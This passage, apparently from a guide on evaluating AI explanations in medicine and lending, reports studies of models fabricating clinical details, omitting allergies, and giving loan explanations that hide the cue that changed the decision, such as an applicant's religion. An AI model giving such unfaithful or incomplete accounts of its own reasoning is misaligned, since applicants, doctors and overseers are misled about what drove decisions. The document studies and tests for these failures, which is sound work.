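| Flu vaccination in October | Nothing about vaccination | Absent (fabrication) | Low |
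| *Not mentioned* | Penicillin allergy, with facial swelling in 2019 | Omission | Possibly fatal |

The source supports four of the five claims, so the explanation scores 80%. The unsupported claim, about a vaccination, would hardly affect the treatment. Omitting the allergy could kill the patient, but it doesn't lower the score because the score covers only the claims that the text makes. If the developer deleted the vaccination claim, the score would rise to 100%, but the explanation would be just as dangerous. Adding five true but trivial claims to the original would raise its score to 90%.

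The claim about the guideline passes because the guideline does recommend amoxicillin, but the same passage makes an exception for people like this patient. A reviewer should read the whole passage and check whether any of its conditions apply to the patient.

Wael Salloum, a co-founder of the clinical AI company Mendel, told MDedge that his company had seen language model summaries that stated "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. That error is easier to catch than the one in the example, because the summary makes a specific claim that the record contradicts.

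### Grading errors by harm

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a grading system that developers of other tools could adapt. Reviewers first label an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They then place it on a five-level scale that combines the severity of the possible injury with the number of patients affected. An error that could kill one patient belongs in the second-highest level, and one that could kill several belongs in the highest. The number of patients matters especially for software, since a tool that overlooks one patient's allergy list will probably overlook others.

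Grading fabrications by severity can change which model looks safest. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. Of the 500 answers, 90% contained some fabrication by the broadest definition, but only 13% contained one that could have changed a patient's treatment. The models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the first measure and from 10% to 16% on the second. Much of the difference between models on the first measure came from references the researchers couldn't verify, which waste a doctor's time but don't necessarily make the advice wrong.

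The 13% depends on the researchers' own grading. When they tried other definitions of a clinically important error, fabrications of any kind were about two to eight times as common as clinically important ones. Almost half of the questions contained an invented product, concept or study, so neither percentage describes ordinary use.

### How often models fabricate and omit

Published fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of these summaries. The rates vary partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because some researchers count sentences while others count whole documents.

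The 1.47% matches the rate that Asgari and colleagues found in one of the most thorough studies. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors, using 18 set-ups. Fifty doctors took part in the review. Two of them checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

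| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that fabrications were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that they produced more than three times as many major errors. A doctor who relies on one of these notes is therefore more likely to be misled by something missing than by something invented.

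The totals combine good and bad set-ups, and the prompt made a large difference. One revision told GPT-4 to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to always state whether the patient had drug allergies. Over 25 notes, major fabrications fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another set-up, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions.

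The best set-up for structured notes produced two major fabrications and no major omissions, but the researchers had refined its prompt on the same 25 transcripts, so it would probably do worse on new consultations. They also compared their results with an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions, but they counted only major errors in the AI notes and all errors in the human ones. With minor omissions included, their two best set-ups left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note, a much smaller advantage over people.

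Studies of treatment advice also find that omissions are common. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), which covers stroke care, single models had a mean fabrication rate of 34% and a mean omission rate of 39%. Dividing the work among several cooperating models lowered these rates to 21% and 25%.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI advice on questions that family doctors send to specialists. The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on automating such assessments.

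*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from bad advice. Across its six models, the lowest omission score (0.79) was higher than the highest score for bad advice (0.61). A Claude Opus model had the lowest omission score, and Opus also did the grading, so the ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the overall pattern of higher scores for omissions.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reviewed summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A developer should report the number of errors at each level of harm, because a single missed allergy would barely change the average.

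### Planting a false detail

Checking claims against a record can't reveal errors in the record itself. Researchers test how models handle such errors by planting false entries.

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 invented patient cases, each with one made-up test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* cites a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail, for instance by explaining what it meant for the patient.

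| Model and prompt | Cases in which the model elaborated |
|---|---|
| Six models, ordinary prompt | 66% |
| Six models, prompt with a caution | 44% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 53% |
| GPT-4o, prompt with a caution | 23% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 65% |
| GPT-5, prompt with a caution | 8% |

The GPT-5 figures come from *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025). With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o and may have been worse, but a caution had a far larger effect on it. Reducing the randomness of the models' output made no significant difference in the first study. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so a developer has to repeat the test on the model and prompt that the product will use.

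A false detail can also look like ordinary advice. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* (2026) describes a study for *The Lancet Digital Health* in which two physicians inserted one false recommendation, such as cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, into each of a set of real discharge notes. Twenty models, prompted to identify incorrect or fabricated information, still accepted the false recommendation nearly half the time. They were less likely to accept false claims taken from social media, and the formal style of a hospital note may have made the advice seem credible. Larger models generally did better.

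A developer can easily run this test on a decision-support tool by adding one false detail to each of 100 real records and counting the explanations that use it as a reason. The set should also include real but rare medical tests and diseases, because a model with a strong caution in its prompt might dismiss those too. The best response to "serum neurostatin" would be to tell the doctor that the entry doesn't match any known test.

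### Misleading notes and misread images

Real records contain less obvious problems, such as a colleague's mistaken guess. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, studied this with 5,811 cases that hospital staff had referred to dermatologists. Five models suggested possible diagnoses from photographs of the skin, with or without the referring clinician's note. The best model, GPT-4.1, had the correct diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 25% of cases with photographs alone and 39% with the notes added.

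The notes also led the model away from correct answers. Of the cases that GPT-4.1 had diagnosed correctly from the photographs, it got 23% wrong after seeing a note that suggested a diagnosis and 33% wrong after seeing a note that didn't. For LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, the figures were 71% and 57%. Some of these changes may be normal variation between runs. The comparison also groups the notes by whether they suggested a diagnosis, not by whether the suggestion was right, so it can't show how many of these errors came from clinicians' mistakes.

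Checking each claim against the record would miss this kind of error. If a note says "probably eczema" and the explanation gives the referring clinician's suspicion of eczema as a reason, the record supports the claim. To test for the error, a developer can replace the suggested diagnosis in some notes with a plausible wrong one and count how often the tool adopts it.

Jiang and colleagues trace most of the wrong diagnoses to misread images. Dermatologists rated the text of several open models for factual accuracy and for how specifically it described the case. The better models often scored close to the maximum for accuracy, whether or not the diagnosis was right. But on the hospital cases, MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, scored 4.1 to 4.3 for specificity when its diagnosis was correct and 1.1 to 1.2 when it was wrong. The wrong answers mostly contained true statements about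 skin disease that did not describe what was visible in the photograph.

Such statements would be consistent with a medical textbook, so someone has to compare them with the image to catch the error. That person needs training to check a claim such as "the rash has a raised border." In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), models described findings that weren't on the scan in 81% of assessments when they had no information about the patient and in 67% when they did.

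### Citations and retrieval

Many developers add a retrieval step, in which a program finds relevant passages in the record or guideline and gives them to the language model before it writes. The model can then cite a passage after each sentence. Without retrieval, models often cite sources that nobody can find. In Allaf and Ozcan's test, database searches found no match for 16% of Claude Opus 4.5's references and 49% of Llama 3.3's. A few of the unmatched references may exist outside those databases.

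Retrieval also seems to improve the content. The clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest error rates in *First, do NOHARM*. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a system in which mandatory web searches cut fabrications from about 10% to 3% but made users wait three to five times as long.

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the sentence it follows. Suppose an explanation cites page 12 of a guideline for the claim that amoxicillin is safe after a mild penicillin reaction. Page 12 discusses penicillin allergy but recommends choosing another drug. Because the link works and the topic is right, a busy doctor may assume someone has checked the citation. A reviewer needs to confirm that the source exists, that it is the current version or the right patient's record, and that the passage supports the whole sentence.

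Tracing numbers back to the prompt has a similar weakness. The system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* rejects any text containing a number that wasn't in the prompt, which blocks invented measurements. But it would still accept text that reports a kidney reading correctly and wrongly calls it normal.

### Automatic checks and expert reviewers

An entailment checker is a fairly small model that judges whether one text follows from another. A developer can also give the passage and the claim to a second large language model and ask whether the passage supports the claim. *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods and human reviewers on 646 pairs of medical answers. In most pairs, the answers were almost identical, but one contained a small false change, such as "without head injuries" in place of "with head injuries".

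| Who or what judged | Evidence available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The right passage | up to 91% |
| Language model with examples in its prompt | None | 57–60% |
| Language model | A wrong passage | as low as 35% |
| Entailment checker | The right passage | 57% |
| Three people with biomedical training | An excerpt found by search | 53% |

The scores balance missed fabrications against false alarms, and guessing would score about 50%. A language model was a good judge when it had the right passage, while the entailment checker did little better than guessing with the same passage. With the wrong passage, a language model could do worse than with none. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 33%, so a score of 35% suggests that the model gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Letting the model answer "the passage doesn't mention this" might help, because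 many such answers would suggest that the search had failed.

These pairs were harder than typical errors, because Kwok and colleagues kept only fabrications that a language model had failed to detect. One of the detectors caught 82% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 76% of wrong numbers, but only 59% of changes that added or removed a negation. Negations made up nearly a third of the fabrications in Asgari and colleagues' notes, so a developer should test the checker on them separately. Errors that name the wrong side of the body may also need a separate test. They accounted for 45% of the fabrications in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025), a study of reports on removing blood clots after a stroke.

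Kwok and colleagues also tried sending doubtful cases to a person. Their program withheld a verdict when the question and the passage had few words in common. This raised the score on the remaining cases from 61% to 74%. Half of the passages were deliberately wrong and shared almost no words with the question, so they were easy to spot. An outdated guideline for the same disease would share most of its words with the current one, so the filter would let it through. The filter also left at least half of the cases for people to judge.

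Language models are more reliable judges when the question is simple and the right answer is known. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a model compared suggested diagnoses with those made by dermatologists, and its judgments agreed closely with human reviewers' (a score of about 0.87 out of 1). In *MedFabric*, model judges had to pick the false answer from a pair, and they were consistent only about half the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Showing a judge one claim at a time is safer.

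| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with citations | Invented sources | Real sources that don't support the sentence | Slower responses |
| Entailment checker | Some plain contradictions | Many one-word errors | Low |
| Second language model | Most small errors, if it has the right passage | Errors when the search fails | A model call for each claim |
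| Expert review | Omissions, misread images, serious harm | Small errors, if the expert sees only an excerpt | Many hours of skilled work |

Experts need the full source to check an explanation reliably. Working from excerpts, the reviewers in *MedFabric* did little better than chance. When Kwok and colleagues had disputed cases checked against the complete document, 86% of the sampled fabrications were confirmed as real errors. Reviewing the full source takes much more work, however. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript had 110, so the search for omissions covered almost four times as much text as the search for fabrications. A hospital record can be far longer than the transcript of one consultation. The researchers call human review on this scale unsustainable and suggest that language models do the first screening while clinicians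 inspect a sample.

A developer can avoid much of this work for the most dangerous omissions by listing the facts that an explanation must include. For a medication, the list might include allergies, pregnancy, kidney function and other drugs. A program can look these up in the record and hold back any explanation that doesn't mention a relevant one. In the pneumonia example, it could compare amoxicillin with the allergy list and stop the recommendation before the language model writes anything. Some allergies appear only in a doctor's free-text notes, so clinicians would still need to read a sample of complete records.

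## Testing explanations a model gives for its own judgement

When a language model explains its own judgement, there is no list of its actual reasons to check the explanation against. A reviewer can confirm from a loan file that an applicant's debts take up 45% of her income, but not that those debts led the model to refuse her.

A developer can still learn a good deal by changing the file and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, an accurate explanation should mention whatever the developer changed.

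### The cue-change test

The basic test uses a cue that should not affect the decision, such as whether the applicant wrote her covering note in formal or casual English.

1. Run the model on a set of real files.
2. Change only the cue. Here, that means rewriting the note in casual English without changing any facts.
3. Run the model again in a new conversation, so that its first answer can't influence the second.
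4. Pick out the files in which the decision changed.
5. Read the new explanation for each of these files and count how many give the cue as a reason.

disclosure rate = explanations that give the cue as a reason / decisions that changed

Suppose a bank runs this test on 200 loan files. The casual wording changes 40 decisions, and 6 of the new explanations mention it. The disclosure rate is 6/40, or 15%. In the other 34 cases, the applicant would get a list of reasons that omits the wording that changed the decision. The rate excludes the remaining 160 files because the wording had no visible effect on those decisions. With only 40 changed decisions, the estimate is rough (95% interval about 7% to 29%).

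Some of the 40 changes may have nothing to do with the cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that random variation and small differences in the prompt changed 1% to 5% of models' answers to exam questions. In 200 files, that would be 2 to 10 changes. If 8 of the bank's 40 changes were random, the disclosure rate for the rest would be 6/32, or 19%. The bank can estimate the random share by running the unchanged files twice. Random changes should also go both ways about equally often, so if 36 approvals became refusals and only 4 refusals became approvals, the casual wording probably had an effect.

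The bank also has to decide when an explanation counts as giving the cue as a reason. "The applicant sent an informal note" does not count, because it only describes the file. If the tone of the note changed the decision, "The tone of the note played no part" is worse than not mentioning the tone, so the bank should count such denials separately.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a large version of this test on seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It presented the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when explaining the refusal and as outweighed by good credit when explaining the approval. A reader who checked the ratio against the file would have found nothing wrong with either explanation.

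Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, and they also usually did not cite the tone. A developer can use the same method to compare social groups by swapping a name or a pronoun.

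Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to read the explanations, and it agreed with human readers on 84% of a sample of 100. At that rate, it would misread about 6 of the bank's 40 explanations, the same number that mentioned the cue. A person should read the explanations instead, since 40 can be read in an afternoon.

### Cues that nobody tried

The test covers only the cues that someone thought to include. A loan file contains hundreds of details that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day the applicant sent it and the order in which she listed her debts. A bank that has tested ten of them still doesn't know whether the others influence the model.

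Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step by having a language model read 30 sample files for each task and propose cues. They acknowledge that any cue the language model doesn't propose goes untested. When they repeated the loan test five times on one model, they found an effect of gender in every run but an effect of English proficiency in only four. A bank should therefore run such a search more than once and also ask loan officers for suggestions.

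A cue can also influence the model without changing any decisions. If casual wording raises an applicant's estimated risk from 0.20 to 0.30 and the bank's limit is 0.40, she is still approved, but the same increase would push an applicant at 0.35 over the limit. Where the model gives risk estimates, comparing them can reveal influence that comparing decisions would miss. Some cues may matter only in combination, and changing one at a time won't reveal their effect.

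A high disclosure rate doesn't make the decisions acceptable. "We refused your application partly because of your informal note" may be an accurate explanation, but the bank would still have to fix the model.

### Changing what the explanation does mention

A developer can also test the reasons stated in the explanation. If the stated reason is the applicant's debts, the developer can lower them to a comfortable level and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application, the refusal did not depend on the debts alone, although they may have been one of several reasons that were each sufficient.

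Replacing a figure with a realistic one is a better test than deleting it. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still label a review as positive or negative after someone removes every word that expresses an opinion. The model is then drawing on something other than the words it cites. They also warn that unnatural text can cause a model to refuse the task, which would look like a changed decision.

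Some explanations already contain a testable prediction, such as "we would have approved a loan of €8,000." *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the model must judge the altered case in a new conversation, because seeing its original answer would bias the result.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten older open models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model had to edit a text just enough to change its own judgement. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When asked to state their key reasons first, the models made smaller edits that were closer to what people considered important, but these edits changed the judgement less often, so a developer who asked reviewers which edits looked more sensible would have chosen the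 less accurate method.

### Two credit studies that used SHAP values

Developers can also use SHAP values to estimate how much each input affected a language model's judgement, without relying on the model's own explanation. Two 2025 studies by one research group compared SHAP values with the models' own explanations.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) records from LendingClub, an American lending platform, and had them estimate the probability that borrowers would repay. They calculated SHAP values for 250 loans and also asked each model whether each input would help, hurt or make no difference.

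The paper reports detailed comparisons for two inputs, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan's sub-grade (a credit rating). The models' statements matched the SHAP values in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Gemma's statement that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts an applicant, because its SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. The summary's claim that the explanations "often fail to align" with the SHAP values is stronger than these comparisons support.

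In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison with four small open models. They added data on Polish company bankruptcies and on Hong Kong finance workers whose licences might expire. The table shows the number of inputs whose stated direction matched the SHAP values when the models also had to give a short rationale.

| Model | Bankruptcy | Loan repayment | Licence expiry | Average |
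|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 of 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 15 | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 15 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 29% |

Without a rationale, the averages were slightly lower, at 25% to 50%. Guessing among three possible answers would match about 33% of the time. Mismatches occurred even among the three most influential inputs. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models responded to words in the input names, such as "profit" or "cash", and recommend testing the models with neutral input names.

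The wording of the question may account for some of the mismatches. The models had to label each input's impact as positive, neutral or negative, and in the bankruptcy data "positive" meant that the input made bankruptcy more likely. A model may have labelled high profits "positive" because they are good for the company. Agreement was highest for loan repayment (25 of 48 across the four models), where the positive outcome was also the good one, compared with 29 of 80 for bankruptcy.

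The prompt was also about each input in general and did not include a particular case, so the answers may reflect what the model has learned about finance rather than its account of any one decision. A letter to an applicant explains a specific decision, and neither study systematically tested explanations of that kind.

### Why a mismatch is not proof

SHAP values for a language model are estimates, so a mismatch between them and the model's explanation can come from errors in either. Both credit studies used only four random orders for adding the inputs, out of a very large number of possible orders, and filled in missing details from five typical cases. Mixing details from different borrowers can also create impossible applications, such as a loan with the best grade and the worst sub-grade. A model's response to these applications may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

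Random variation in the model's output causes a further problem, which *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses mathematically. SHAP values add up to the prediction because each partial set of inputs appears in the calculation once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the software runs the model separately each time, it may get 0.42 and then 0.47, and the difference stays in the sum. Reusing the first answer makes the values add up again, but it also makes the model look more consistent than it is.

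Faster methods have their own errors. The simplest removes one input at a time. Suppose a model refuses an applicant only if she has both high debts and a short work history. Removing either one reverses the refusal, so this method attributes the whole refusal to each, and the contributions add up to twice the effect.

The models in the credit studies were also poor at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. In the broader study, their average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The SHAP values of such weak models may be small and unstable.

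A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate. To test the stated reason about Gemma's debt ratio, a developer could take 200 real files, raise the ratio from 10% to 30%, and run each version several times. If the estimated chance of repayment goes up, the stated reason is wrong about how the model behaves on those files. Agreement isn't proof either, because a model may repeat the textbook claim that high debts hurt applicants and be right about itself by coincidence.

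### Planted hints, 2023 to 2026

Researchers developed the cue-change test mostly on exam questions, where they can plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They examined the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. According to Chua and Evans, models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, followed the hints and then justified their answers without mentioning the hints.

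In a different test, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing after the second of ten sentences, it was probably settled before the model wrote the other eight.

In 2025, Chua and Evans tested three reasoning models, which are trained to solve problems through long chains of thought, with hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D." When this hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. But when a user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", models that changed their answer almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason. Later that year, Chen and colleagues reported that, across six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the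 hint's influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the six-hint experiment on 12 open models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' disclosure rates ranged from 40% to 90% and had little to do with model size. Models disclosed hints about an illicitly obtained answer key most often (79%) and hints about their own supposed earlier answer least often (36%).

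DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 75% in this experiment, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. The rate also depended on how the explanations were read, with two automatic methods giving averages of 70% and 83% for the same set of responses. A published rate is therefore of little use to a bank, which has to test its own model with its own cues and definition of disclosure.

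Most of these figures describe the chain of thought, which many products hide. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

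The answer itself referred to the hint in about a third of cases. The gap between reasoning and answers is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the search counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are likely to turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. But none of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained such a word. Developers need to test the text that users will see.

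In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would disclose hints when instructed to. Without the instruction, the models mentioned hints in 21% of all trials, including those where the hint had no effect. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Explicitly instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the figure to 100%, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, and the models also appeared to report hints in 68% of questions that had none.

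That last figure may be too high. Mehta's software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", so a truthful "I notice no hints" would apparently have counted as a false report. Still, a bank that adds such an instruction should also test it on files without the cue and have a person read the results.

### Does an omission make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model. When they replaced reasoning that didn't mention the hint with three dots, the answer changed in many cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. They also generated many responses to each question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned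 the professor's opinion was close to 90%, but for two other models it stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, generating more responses hardly increased the chance that one would mention it.

This distinction matters more for research on how models reason than for an applicant. She receives one letter, not 16, and a letter that omits the factor that changed the decision misleads her even if the rest of it is faithful.

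Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in favour of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly about people's health, jobs or finances. Other language models acted as the observers and made predictions with and without the explanation.

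normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% counts as a gain of 20%, because it adds 4 of the 20 points available. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more helpful than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them.

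However, in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose which pedestrians a car would hit. It let the car continue, on the principle of not intervening, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it made the car swerve. People may be misled in the same way. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made human participants more accurate and more confident.

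These results are compatible with low disclosure rates. An explanation can name the main financial factors correctly, and so predict most decisions, while leaving out a cue that changes a few close ones. A bank needs both tests, because it can't tell from a good average that the tone of a covering note changed 40 decisions.

### Reasons as arguments to be checked

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, whatever produced them. An argument can be sound even if it played no part in the model's judgement. In medicine, for example, the model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor.

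This works only if the reader can check the argument and is free to reject it. A loan officer can look up the debt ratio and decide whether 45% is too high. But checking the argument won't reveal a hidden cue. In the pair of applications that differed in religion, an officer could have accepted either argument, but the applicant's religion would still have determined which one the officer read. Having the model argue for both refusal and approval every time would reduce this problem, though the cue could still make one side sound stronger.

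The interface would also have to make clear what the text is. The heading could be "Arguments for and against this loan" rather than "Why this loan is too risky", which presents the text as the cause of the recommendation. Below it, the bank could write: "An AI system wrote these arguments. They may not be what led to its recommendation. Check the figures against the file before you decide." Each figure should link to its place in the file. The bank would need user tests to find out whether officers read the notice or simply trust a long chain of reasoning.

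No notice can make this approach work for the applicant, who doesn't make the decision but wants to know what led to it and what she could change. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If a bank has to give her the reasons, it would do better to make the decision with a separate scoring model and use the language model only to put the reasons for the score into words.

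## Testing whether explanations differ between social groups

A bank that checks every letter against its table of reasons can still treat social groups unequally. It can find these differences only by comparing letters across groups, and it has to know their causes to fix them.

### An audit of 400 unfavourable decisions

In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues published the most detailed audit of this kind to date. They trained scoring models on four public datasets, excluding protected attributes, and took 100 unfavourable predictions from each.

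| People in the data | Prediction | Decision to explain | Attributes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Bad credit risk | Loan refused | Sex, age, foreign worker status |
| Saudi employees | Will leave the company | Promotion refused | Sex, age, health problems |
| Portuguese students | Will fail the final year | Compulsory extra classes | Sex, age, health |
| American law students | Will fail the bar exam | Law school place refused | Sex, race |

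The decisions, such as refusing a promotion to someone a model expected to leave their job, were hypothetical. The researchers also set the risk limits low enough to produce many refusals, so a student with a 10% predicted risk of failing was judged to need extra classes.

Five language models explained each decision under three conditions. The prompt either included the person's protected attributes, omitted them, or stated one of them falsely, for example by presenting a woman as a man, while keeping the rest of the file unchanged. Every prompt also stated that the scoring model had not used the protected attributes, so there was no reason for the explanations to depend on them.

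The researchers then compared the texts' accuracy, their tone and the inputs they mentioned. They used xAI's Grok 4.20 as the extractor, checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. They also rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference, so the extractor probably didn't create false differences. But it may have missed errors that would have revealed real differences.

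### Five comparisons, and the cause each one isolates

The three conditions allow five comparisons. The table uses sex as the example.

| Comparison | Texts compared | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Women's and men's, with sex disclosed | The files, the label or both |
| Indirect | Women's and men's, with sex withheld | The files |
| Disclosure | The same woman's, with sex disclosed and withheld | Stating her sex at all |
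| Direct | The same woman's, presented as a woman and as a man | Which sex the prompt states |
| Value | Those of women presented as men, and those of actual men | The files, even under the same label |

The indirect comparison is weaker when a file reveals the applicant's sex, which the prompt leaves out. For example, the language model can infer it from a mention of maternity leave and respond to it. The value comparison helps because the prompt states the same sex for everyone. It also catches effects that appear only when the label is visible, such as a model treating a short career as a warning sign only in people it identifies as men.

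### Errors that fall more often on one group

When the protected attributes were disclosed, the five models differed most in sign accuracy, the share of reasons whose direction they got right.

| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
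| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each explanation covered three main reasons, so if errors were spread at random, Claude's 98.6% accuracy would mean about 96% of its letters had every direction right, compared with 36% of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, but age doesn't fully account for the gap, since Ministral 14B came out in late 2025. Both models are cheap, and a bank might choose a small one like Ministral so it can run the model on its own computers and keep applicants' files private.

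Of the wrong directions, 86% presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. The two small models made this error for more than half of all favourable inputs, and Claude made it for 3%. Three favourable values in the German data sound bad: no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, so it can be expected to produce false letters like the loan applicant's.

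Such errors can hurt one group more even if the language model doesn't use group membership. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for everyone it applied to. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini described it as raising the risk, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". About 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important reason right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

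With groups of about 50, the true gap could be roughly 15 to 52 percentage points. The one mistake could account for most of the gap. If short experience was the top reason for everyone who had it, reversing it 95% of the time would give a false top reason to about 50% of the women and 25% of the men. A woman who believed the false reason might spend years building up experience before applying again, and the scoring model would count that experience against her.

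GPT-4o mini made the same mistake with younger employees. It got the top reason's direction right for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30, and for 32% when the researchers presented the same employees as older, so the age label made little difference. For employees who were actually older, it was right 68% of the time. The errors therefore came from other information in the files of younger employees, who usually had short careers.

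Other errors occurred when none of the listed reasons supported the decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three main inputs pointed towards passing, and Mistral Large and Ministral 14B often described a strength as a risk. For students who had never failed a class, they wrote, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

Students in poor health were in this position more often than others (44% versus 25%). With the attributes withheld, Ministral's sign accuracy was 56% for them and 75% for students in good health. For Mistral Large, the figures were 83% and 92%. The 10% risk limit probably made this problem more common than it would be in a real product. A developer can check for it in advance by counting the refusals in which every listed reason is favourable.

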